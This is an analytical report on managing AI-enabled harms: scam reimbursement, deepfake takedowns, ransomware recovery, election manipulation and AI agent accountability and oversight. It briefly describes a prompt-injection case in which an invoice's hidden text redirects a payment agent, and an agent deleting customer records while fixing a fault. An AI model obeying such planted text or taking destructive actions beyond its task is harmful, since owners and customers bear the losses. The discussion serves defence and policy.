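Attackers eventually run out of new flaws to find if a program has a limited number of them and each repair lasts, but not if developers add flaws as quickly as they remove them. Some repairs remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. Rewriting the program in a language that prevents such errors would remove most of them and stop developers from adding more.

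| What needs protecting | How fast is repair? | How many systems? | Is the fix final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web browser | Days or weeks | Many, but most update automatically | Yes, for that flaw |
| Old hospital equipment | Years, or never | Many, with separate owners | Yes, once the owner replaces it |
| Staff logins | Months, to issue security keys | Every account | Largely, against fake login pages |
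| Staff judgement | Slow, with a small effect | Every employee | No, since the next email can be different |

These are rough judgements, but they suggest that AI could soon help people defending browsers more than people attacking them, while still giving the advantage to those who attack old hospital equipment. Defenders may never gain a lasting advantage against fraud that relies on persuasion, because a fraudster can always invent another story. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may do a lot of damage in the years when flaws are easy to find and slow to repair.

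### Signs that a defence exists only on paper

An organisation can record a lot of defensive activity without being any safer. On average, 84% of the hospital staff were up to date with their annual security training, but Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently staff had completed it and whether they clicked on simulated phishing emails. A falling click rate can also mislead, because a company could cut its rate from 31% to 2% just by switching from the vacation email to the password email.

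If a manager knows how many software patches the company has received but not how many machines are running them, that is a warning sign. Anthropic cautions that its count of patched flaws doesn't show that users have widely installed the patches. The company's list of machines may also be incomplete, and the missing ones are often the oldest. After an important repair, somebody should try a slightly different version of the original attack, in case the patch blocks only the version that was reported.

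Detection fails in a similar way when software raises an alarm at night and nobody reads it until morning. A second approval adds little if the manager has never refused a payment the clerk had accepted. The company can test its defences by having someone imitate the director's voice, phone the clerk and ask for an urgent transfer.

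## Remedy: limiting the damage after the first harm

Suppose the clerk believes the cloned voice and sends the money. If the company notices quickly, the receiving bank may be able to freeze the account before the fraudster empties it. The bank can then send back any money still in the account. If the money is gone, a bank or an insurer can compensate the company from its own funds.

When a bank compensates a fraud victim instead of recovering the stolen money, the fraudster keeps the money and somebody else bears the loss. That can still do a lot of good, because a pensioner who loses £10,000 usually suffers more than 10,000 bank customers would if they each paid £1. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes for cyberattacks because such schemes spread the cost. But compensation makes further losses less likely only if it gives whoever pays a reason to prevent them.

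### Making banks pay for scams

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to repay most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the customer approves the payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), sets out the terms. The victim's bank must normally repay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. Banks don't have to repay more than £85,000 per claim, but over 99% of eligible claims fall below the cap. They may deduct up to £100, and they may refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, unless the customer was especially vulnerable to the scam.

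The rule protects only individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a larger company that pays a fraudster has no right to a refund under it. It also does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Before the rule, receiving banks generally repaid nothing, although they run the accounts in which fraudsters collect the money. Suppose a new check would cost a bank £300,000 a year and prevent £500,000 of fraud. The bank would lose £300,000 by installing it if it repaid no victims, but gain £200,000 if it repaid them all in full. If it repaid half, it would save £250,000 and still lose £50,000. Splitting repayment between the sending and receiving banks gives both a reason to act, but a weaker one than either would have if it repaid the whole amount.

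### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics found that scam losses on the main bank transfer system were 21%, or £73 million, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The fraud rate fell by between 52% and 94% at the five banks that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, and by at most 23% at the five that had received the least.

We would expect this if liability changed the banks' behaviour, since the banks with the most fraud had the most to lose. But some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because a more ordinary period usually follows an unusually bad one. The rule also applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

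UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disagrees that fraud fell. By its count, this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. UK Finance dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 concerned payments from before the rule. Frontier Economics compared only scams that victims reported within six months. This makes its comparison fairer, but it leaves out the scams that take longest to report, which are often the largest.

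More recent figures are less encouraging. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), UK Finance counted 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, 25% more than a year earlier, and losses rose 22% to £316 million. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which people typically pay for goods that never arrive. Buyers tend to notice that fairly soon, so late reports of older scams probably don't explain most of the rise in cases. The early improvement may have been temporary, or fraud might have grown even faster without the rule.

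Banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which is less than the £73 million fall in fraud. But losses on payments abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise by pushing fraudsters towards foreign accounts, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, even after allowing for scams not yet reported. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits probably exceed the costs, because AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have increased fraud.

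### Refunds and careless customers

PSR (2026) reports that banks returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims during the rule's first 18 months. This excludes the claims that banks ruled ineligible, almost a third of the 438,300 that customers made. Some of those were ordinary disputes with a seller. Across all the scam losses that Frontier Economics examined, the share returned rose from 54% to 65%. Total repayments stayed about the same because banks repaid a larger share of a smaller loss. For somebody who has just paid a fraudster and doesn't yet know whether the claim is eligible, 65% is the better guide.

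Refunds could make customers less careful, but the PSR sees no sign of this, since banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. That is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to apply even when they think a customer fell short of it. A survey from January 2025 gives stronger evidence. Only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, and the rest could not have become less careful because of it. Customers could still take less care as more of them learn about the rule, though they would have a reason to stay careful because a refund doesn't remove the distress of being deceived.

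### The older American limit on card fraud

The United States has limited customers' liability for card fraud since the 1970s. If a thief uses someone's credit card, the cardholder owes at most $50. The limit for debit cards is also $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of discovering it, but rises to $500 after that. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything the thief takes later. The debit rule gives customers a reason to report quickly, which helps the bank stop further theft.

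Card companies and shops bear most of the remaining losses, so they gain from software that spots unusual purchases. In 2001 the security engineer Ross Anderson compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer. Anderson argued that British banks became careless as a result and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

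The American limits cover payments the customer did not authorise. An American who believes a cloned voice and makes the transfer personally usually has no such protection. The UK rule was meant to close this gap for British customers.

Neither country's rule makes social networks or phone companies pay a share. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that 66% of push payment scams in 2025 began online and another 17% began by phone or text. Banks have an obvious interest in passing on some of the cost, but their argument is reasonable. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one major platform in a test, detection of fraudulent adverts improved by 30%, but a platform that bears none of the loss has less reason to cooperate in this way routinely.

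### How much of this fraud involves AI?

Nobody knows how much fraud involves AI. The City of London Police received 956 fraud reports in 2025–26 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. The reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The national reporting service recorded 299,046 offences in 2024–25, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics, so known AI cases made up about one in 1,550 that year.

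The true share is probably much higher, because victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a good voice clone goes unnoticed. Part of the increase may also reflect growing awareness of AI. Banks don't need to establish whether the fraudster used AI before they repay a victim, since the rule applies either way.

Refund rights are less clear when the victim uses AI. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security research institute RUSI, gives the example of a small business that lets an AI agent pay its routine invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use different bank details, and the agent follows the instruction. The bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment in advance, which would rule out a refund for unauthorised fraud. The scam rule might not apply either, because it covers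 consumers whom a fraudster deceives, and here the fraudster deceived only the software.

### Taking down intimate images

The most urgent remedy for a victim of a sexual deepfake is to stop the image spreading, because it can't be recovered the way a bank can recover money. Since May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

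Even 48 hours can be long enough for copies to spread. If there is one copy at first and the number doubles every 12 hours, a platform that acts after 12 hours has two copies to remove, while one that acts after 48 hours has 16, and some may already be on other sites. The Act does nothing about copies saved on people's phones, and a foreign website may ignore it.

To stop people from re-uploading the image, a platform can compute a short digital fingerprint of it and block any upload that matches. The simplest kind of fingerprint changes completely if someone crops the picture or alters a single pixel. Other kinds tolerate small changes but sometimes match unrelated pictures. Since the Act mentions only identical copies, a platform could comply and still leave a cropped version online.

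The TAKE IT DOWN Act also makes it tempting to file a false complaint to get a lawful picture, such as a news photograph, taken down. US copyright law lets an uploader contest a removal and sue over a knowingly false complaint, but the Act provides neither safeguard. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful image, but faces no liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. With only two days to decide, many platforms will probably remove whatever people report.

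Useful measures of success would be how quickly platforms act, how often the same image reappears, and how many removed images were lawful. The number of removals would be a poor measure.

### Restoring a health service

A cyberattack on Ireland's health service shows how long restoration can take. In March 2021 someone at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health system, opened a malicious spreadsheet. Intruders spent eight weeks in the network before they encrypted its files on 14 May and demanded a ransom. The HSE shut down its computer systems to contain the attack. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments.

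Six days later, the attackers handed over the decryption key without payment. Even with the key, the HSE took until 21 September, more than four months after the attack, to restore all its servers and 99% of its applications. The consultancy PwC reviewed the attack and found that the HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Without the key, the HSE would probably have lost a lot of data permanently and taken much longer to recover.

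The HSE later put the direct cost at more than €80 million. Insurance can pay for specialists and new equipment after an attack like this, but it can't undo the months patients waited for treatment. The decryption key also couldn't protect the patient records the attackers had already copied.

This attack happened before AI could do much to help intruders, but a hospital rebuilds an encrypted server in much the same way whether or not AI helped to encrypt it. It needs backups that the intruders can't reach, including some made before the break-in. It also needs to know how much data it would lose and how long it would be without its systems. If it makes an offline copy every seven days and needs 30 days to restore everything, it could lose a week of records and would need paper procedures that work for a month. It can only find out whether 30 days is realistic by practising. Bernardi and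 colleagues similarly suggest that cities hold drills for restarting the power grid.

### Harms that money can't undo

If an attack on a hospital kills a patient, compensation can support the family but can't reverse the death. A bank can replace a leaked card number within days, making the old one worthless to the thief, but nobody can replace a patient's leaked medical history or make a published recipe for a poison secret again. Trust is also hard to restore. A government can rerun a manipulated election, but some voters may doubt the second result too.

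Other losses can be repaired one at a time but not all at once. Suppose a country has five teams that can rebuild a hospital's computer systems, and each job takes four weeks. If attackers hit five hospitals, all of them recover within four weeks, but if attackers use AI to hit 50 in the same week, the last ones take 40 weeks to recover.

Insurance has the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a given year. Their insurer should expect to pay about £10 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, claims will exceed £20 million less than once in 500 years, so an insurer with that much money can nearly always pay. But if all the companies depend on the same software, they may all be safe for 99 years and then lose £1 billion together. The average is still £10 million a year, but the insurer goes bankrupt in the year when every company has a claim.

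Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A government can cover these losses because it can borrow and spread the cost over decades. But borrowed money can't immediately replace a damaged power grid's transformers if factories need a year to make them.

A planner can identify many of these cases beforehand by asking what unlimited money could restore the day after the harm. If it could restore very little, as with a death or a leaked medical history, most of the budget should go to prevention. The planner should also ask who else would need the same help that day. An organisation that relies on an outside repair team should find out how many other clients the team has promised to help first. If an attack could hit most of those clients at once, the organisation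 needs to pay for its own spare parts and trained staff in advance.

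## A complete example: election manipulation

We can check each step of Bernardi and colleagues' election example against two years of elections. In their threat model, the use is making synthetic media, such as a fake video that defames a candidate, to manipulate voters. The initial harm is that voters hold false views about the election that they otherwise wouldn't. They might believe the video, get the voting date wrong, or be manipulated into weighing the candidates differently. The impact is a result that doesn't reflect what voters want, less trust in elections, and possibly political instability.

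### Who used AI in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns were the most visible users of synthetic media. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI by May and 164 by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the count had reached 220 videos and $137 million in spending by 11 October. The Wesleyan project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, puts the total at $187 million and reports that Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads. Because use is this uneven, any new rule on AI ads will look partisan, which makes it harder to pass.

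These totals are minimums, because the researchers find AI ads through disclaimers, news reports and their own staff's observations, and these methods miss some AI footage. The totals also include harmless uses, such as an AI-made handshake in place of stock footage, so they don't measure deception. An ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for senator in Texas, is a clearer example of what Bernardi and colleagues feared. It showed an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that Talarico never gave.

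In September, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer about AI, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Advertisers therefore spent about 60% more on the average undisclosed ad than on the average disclosed one. The undisclosed share was over 70% in October.

### Did fake media change votes?

There is little direct evidence that AI-made fakes have changed election results. In 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 that went viral around the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no sign that any of them had changed a result.

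The most commonly cited case is Slovakia's election in September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. His party came second with 18%, against 23% for the winner. But other things also happened in the last days of the campaign, and nobody can separate their effects from the recording's.

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may recognise an ad as AI-made and still absorb its false claims. If so, surveys of whether people can spot deepfakes will underestimate the harm.

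### Persuasion by chatbot

Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, tested a different route, in which the voter talks to a chatbot. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation.

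The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41% further. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. People had probably thought less about psychedelics than about the presidential candidates, which suggests that ballot measures and local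 races are easier targets than presidential elections.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison makes chatbots look more effective than they are, because the participants were paid to take part and a one-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't necessarily change a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI. If 2% of a million voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and 3 in 100 of them change their vote, the campaign gains 600 votes. An advert that reaches 60% of the same voters and changes the vote of 1 in 1,000 of those it reaches also gains 600.

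The 2024 threat model expected manipulators to tailor their messages to individual voters, but the evidence suggests that tailoring adds little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored messages and its general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage either. In the *Science* study, personalisation added only 0.43 points on average.

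Packing the conversation with facts and figures worked much better. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation. But when the researchers told a model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so a chatbot that made only true ones might persuade people just as well.

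This is awkward for the threat model, in which the initial harm is mainly false belief. A voter who changes sides after hearing 20 true but one-sided facts has no false belief as a result. Bernardi and colleagues' definition also covers voters manipulated into weighing the candidates differently from how their "authentic selves" would, but no test can reliably distinguish such manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

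Limits on the best models wouldn't prevent this kind of persuasion. The researchers took an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop and had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model chose the reply it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer.

### Wrong answers in good faith

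Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for a nonprofit. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made someone lose their vote, for example by giving a registration deadline that was too late.

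Claude was wrong on a third of the voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a separate review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time.

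About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those use them to search for information, so roughly a fifth of adults could run into such errors. It is unknown how many asked about voting, believed a wrong answer and then failed to vote.

Bernardi and colleagues listed false information about when and where to vote only as something a manipulator would spread. Their example was a call to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. Their general framework also covers harmful uses by people who mean well, but nobody had applied that part to elections. A wrong voting date does the same damage when a chatbot gives it by mistake, but the threat of prison can deter only people who spread it deliberately.

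### When people dismiss real evidence

If voters know that anyone can fake a video, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit was made with AI. Other photographs and videos of the same crowd showed that the photograph was real.

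Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it did little when they had watched it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common, so the claim may now work better against video.

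In the 2024 threat model, this loss of trust is part of the impact and comes after voters have been misled. But a politician can benefit from the liar's dividend even if no deepfake has fooled anyone, because it depends only on voters knowing that deepfakes exist. Measures that stop people from believing fakes therefore may not reduce it, and some increase it.

### Avoidance: laws and proof of humanity

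By June 2026, more than 30 US states had laws on AI-made media that apply to political ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Most require a label, and no federal law regulates such ads. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork for the number of undisclosed ads. Many of those ads probably broke no law, because they ran in a state without a rule or used AI in a way the rule didn't cover.

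Free speech protections limit such laws in the United States. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one because it restricted too much protected speech, including satire.

Enforcement has also been uneven. Investigators soon traced the fake Biden call to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges. The fine may well deter other consultants, but it would do little to deter a foreign government.

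Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that social networks require "proof of humanity" before someone can open an account. Today, networks usually check new users by sending a code to a phone number, and fraudsters sell access to numbers for this purpose. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the prices for a year, to July 2025. Verifying a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where phone numbers are harder to get. Verifying 25,000 accounts would cost $6,500 at the American price and about $123,000 at the Japanese price, so stricter rules on selling phone numbers could make a large network of fake accounts much more expensive.

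Stronger checks, such as an identity document or an eye scan, would raise the price further but exclude some honest users. None of these checks would have affected Paxton's ad, which appeared under Paxton's own name.

### Defence: provenance, labels, detection and warnings

A provenance record is a signed note attached to a photo or video that lists the device or program that made the file and any edits since. The record can help voters only if every site that handles the file keeps and displays the record. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

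Provenance records are more useful for confirming that a real recording is genuine than for exposing a fake. A news organisation that keeps the signed original of a recording can produce it when a politician claims the recording is fake. A missing record doesn't prove that a video is fake, because most genuine videos have none either.

Labelling content as AI-made has mixed effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines with the label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, and it was equally persuasive with or without a label. A likely reason is that readers have to trust the source of a headline, whereas the reasons in an argument seem just as good whoever wrote them. If so,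 labelling a persuasive chatbot will do little to make it less persuasive.

Detection software does much worse outside the laboratory. On fakes that people shared in 2024, open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard accuracy measure than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human specialists.

Even a good detector would make many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose 1% of a million political videos are fake, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real videos. It will flag 9,000 fakes and 49,500 real videos. If the platform labels all of them as suspected fakes, it will help many politicians dismiss real videos as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. A platform can reasonably use the detector to choose which videos its staff should examine, starting with those that are spreading fastest.

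Awareness campaigns can backfire in the same way. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings didn't help people tell fake videos from real ones, but made them more likely to disbelieve real videos. A campaign would probably do better to teach voters where to check a claim, such as the official site for voting dates, than to tell them to distrust what they see.

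### Remedy: Romania votes again

Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning an election in extreme cases, if there is robust evidence of manipulation. Romania did this a few months after their paper first appeared.

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with 23%. He had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi came second with 19.2% and qualified for the runoff by about 2,700 votes. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

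Two days later the president released intelligence documents about the campaign. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, including almost 800 that were created in 2016 and barely used until then. One supporter had paid TikTok users $381,000. The documents also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems and compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but they contained no proof that Russia had directed it. The court annulled the election on 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff.

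The court's reasons included the non-transparent use of "artificial intelligence", but the published documents mostly concerned coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation system. They contained little about deepfakes. Proof of humanity might have stopped some of the accounts but not the influencers, who were real people. Rules on disclosing payments would have been more relevant.

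Some of the evidence then became less clear. Later in December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. The party said someone had changed the campaign without its approval. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. In September 2025, nine months after the court's decision, Romanian prosecutors said they had found evidence of a Russian disinformation campaign.

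Nobody published an estimate of how many votes the campaign won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so the campaign would have needed to win him roughly that many to put him in the runoff. That is possible in an electorate of 18 million, but the public evidence didn't establish that it happened.

In March 2025, the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won the first round in May with 41%, and the centrist mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, won the runoff with 53.6%. Simion asked the court to annul that result too, and it refused.

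The rerun gave Romania a president whom most other governments and most Romanian parties accepted. Support for the far right didn't fall below the 37% that Georgescu and Simion had won between them in November. First-round turnout was almost unchanged at 53% and rose to 65% in the runoff, so voters hadn't given up on elections. But the annulment led to large protests, and many of Georgescu's supporters believed that the state had stolen the election. It also meant that Romania's next elected president took office five months later than planned.

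A rerun can correct an unrepresentative result but add to the loss of trust, which is the other half of the impact. It will do less damage if the country has decided in advance what evidence would justify a rerun, who will judge that evidence and how much of it the public will see. Romania's court settled these questions in a few days, after the result was known.

### How the plan should change

The 2024 example treats election manipulation as a single route that starts with a deliberate manipulator and passes through a deceived voter. The evidence supports at least five routes, and some lack a deliberate manipulator, a deceived voter, or both.

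| Route | Why the 2024 measures fall short | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign fabricates a rival's words | The campaign isn't hiding, and labels are often optional | A consistent label rule for fabricated speech, and a quick way for the rival to reply |
| A chatbot argues for one side | Its claims may be true, and a label doesn't weaken them | Disclosure of who pays for the chatbot and what its instructions are |
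| A chatbot gives the wrong voting date | Nobody intends harm, so there is nobody to deter | Regular tests before each election, and voting information that software can easily read |
| Coordinated accounts promote a candidate | Many of the people involved are real | Disclosure of payments to influencers, and higher costs for fake accounts |
| A politician dismisses real evidence as fake | Detection errors and general warnings help the politician | Signed originals of genuine recordings |

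An election office with little money should start by dealing with chatbots that give wrong voting dates. Questions about dates have correct answers, so staff can ask every major chatbot the same 50 questions each week and report errors to the developer. Correcting the chatbot modifies the AI system, but the office can also protect voters without the developer's help by mailing the right dates to every household. Where the law allows registration on election day, a voter who missed the usual deadline because they thought it was later can still vote.

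Persuasion by chatbot is harder to plan for because nobody knows how often it happens outside experiments. Platforms and AI companies could publish how many political conversations people have with their chatbots, and researchers could test the same chatbots for bias. Until such figures exist, it would be unwise to spend most of the budget on countering it, or to assume that its effects will be as small as those of past advertising, since voters can argue with a chatbot.

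## When the harm comes from AI agents and reliance on AI decisions

Bernardi and colleagues' third example is institutions' growing reliance on AI, which involves no attacker. AI could eventually replace company directors, policymakers and military commanders.

Relying on AI can create a need for more AI, because once AI produces work that people can't easily check, institutions need AI auditors. The initial harm occurs when AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can effectively oversee them. The impact is the damage caused by bad decisions. A system that makes better decisions than people on average may still sometimes make much worse ones, and a military system could escalate a conflict. In the worst case, people lose control of society to systems whose goals are incompatible with their own.

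This initial harm doesn't fit the paper's general definition well, because it may leave nobody worse off at first. When a hospital lets a more accurate system allocate its beds, no patient is worse off that day, but the hospital loses some of its ability to notice and correct a later mistake. Counting this loss as the initial harm is still useful, because a planner who waits for the first disastrous decision may find that nobody is left who could take over.

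### Misuse, accident and handover

How well the chain of stages works depends on who, if anyone, is directing the system. Bernardi and colleagues note that a system that has escaped control may have no user.

In a case of misuse, a fraudster uses an AI agent to phone accounts clerks in a cloned voice. The agent is a tool, so every stage applies as before. But one fraudster can now run a thousand agents, and the victims may be unable to find out who runs them.

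An accident occurs when an agent does harm while working on a task its owner permitted. For example, an agent might delete customer records while fixing a fault. Running the agent is the use, and the deletion is the initial harm. The two may be only seconds apart, and the owner is often the first victim.

A council might hand over benefit decisions gradually, letting software rank claims, then decide the easy ones, then decide them all. Each step may be sensible, so no single event stands out as the harmful use or the initial harm. The handover also reinforces itself, because once the council has dismissed its caseworkers, it has to rely on the software even more.

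Some cases have features of both misuse and accidents. For example, a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice is misusing a company's AI agent. The company can't control the fraudster, so it needs much the same protection as it does against accidents.

### Avoidance: who should face the penalty?

A court can't fine an AI agent or send it to prison, so the threat of punishment has to be directed at the owner who runs the agent, the deployer that turned a model into a product, or the developer that trained the model. The threat will usually work best against whichever of them can most easily prevent the harm.

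Suppose 10,000 companies use the same agent, and each year one in 1,000 of them loses data worth $200,000. The losses total $2 million a year but average only $200 per company, so few companies would spend $1,000 on a safeguard. The deployer could prevent all these losses by adding a confirmation step for $300,000, but it has little reason to do so if its customers bear the whole loss. If it had to pay a fifth of the annual loss, or $400,000, the step would save it money in the first year.

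When an AI agent is misused, the penalty should fall on its owner, but someone has to identify the owner first. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company, and compare it to a car's number plate. Most people who deal with the agent wouldn't need to see the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could keep the name and release it for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

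Some identity binding already exists. When an agent logs in to its owner's bank account, the bank knows whose account it is. Agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system. Identity binding also has drawbacks for honest people, because stored identities can leak and the loss of anonymity can discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for every use.

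*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an AI agent to its owner without requiring every owner to register. Someone who encounters an unknown agent plants a marker in text the agent will read, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for the marker. In tests on real agents, markers made of particular words worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. For owners who are hiding, the researchers built markers based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing. Filtering them out makes the agent worse at its task. But the search depends on the company's records, so it won't find someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

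### Defence: limiting what an agent can do

Most agents need only part of their owner's access. An agent that answers customers' questions needs to read bookings but not delete them, so the owner can give it a read-only key. Bernardi and colleagues list limits on an AI system's access to resources under avoidance. Once an agent is working on a permitted task, though, the use has begun, so the limit acts as defence.

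Services that interact with AI agents need to tell them apart. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. A website could then block one faulty agent without blocking every customer of the same AI company. Investigators could also connect an agent with the sub-agents it created to do parts of a task. Identifiers help only if services recognise them, and criminals could use them to pick out valuable targets.

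A service could also give agents a separate way to connect, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a malicious message started spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the channel and keep serving its human customers. This would achieve little if most agents connected the way humans do, so the channel has to be faster or more convenient than the human interface.

Others could use certificates to learn which tools an agent can reach or how closely people supervise it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a discouraging precedent. The company often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and one study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. When a certifier doesn't check carefully, untrustworthy businesses have the most reason to seek its certificate.

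An owner can also require human approval. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer", which combines software that flags doubtful actions with a way for someone to stop or correct them. It can also record who approved what, which helps to settle responsibility later. Its weakness is that reviewing can take too much time. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check takes three minutes. The reviewer has two hours of work a day if the software flags 2% of the actions, but 20 hours if it flags 20%, and will then soon be approving actions without reading them.

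Human approval makes sense mainly for actions that are hard to undo. An AI reviewer can check everything else, though it costs money to run and a cheaper one will miss more. A company on a small budget should probably start with approval steps and ways to undo mistakes, because both help the company even if no one else adopts them.

### Remedy: stopping, undoing and paying

Shutting an agent down only prevents further damage. If an agent wrongly sends one refund a second and nobody notices for ten minutes, 600 refunds will have gone out. The owner also needs to cancel the agent's access keys, in case programs it started are still running.

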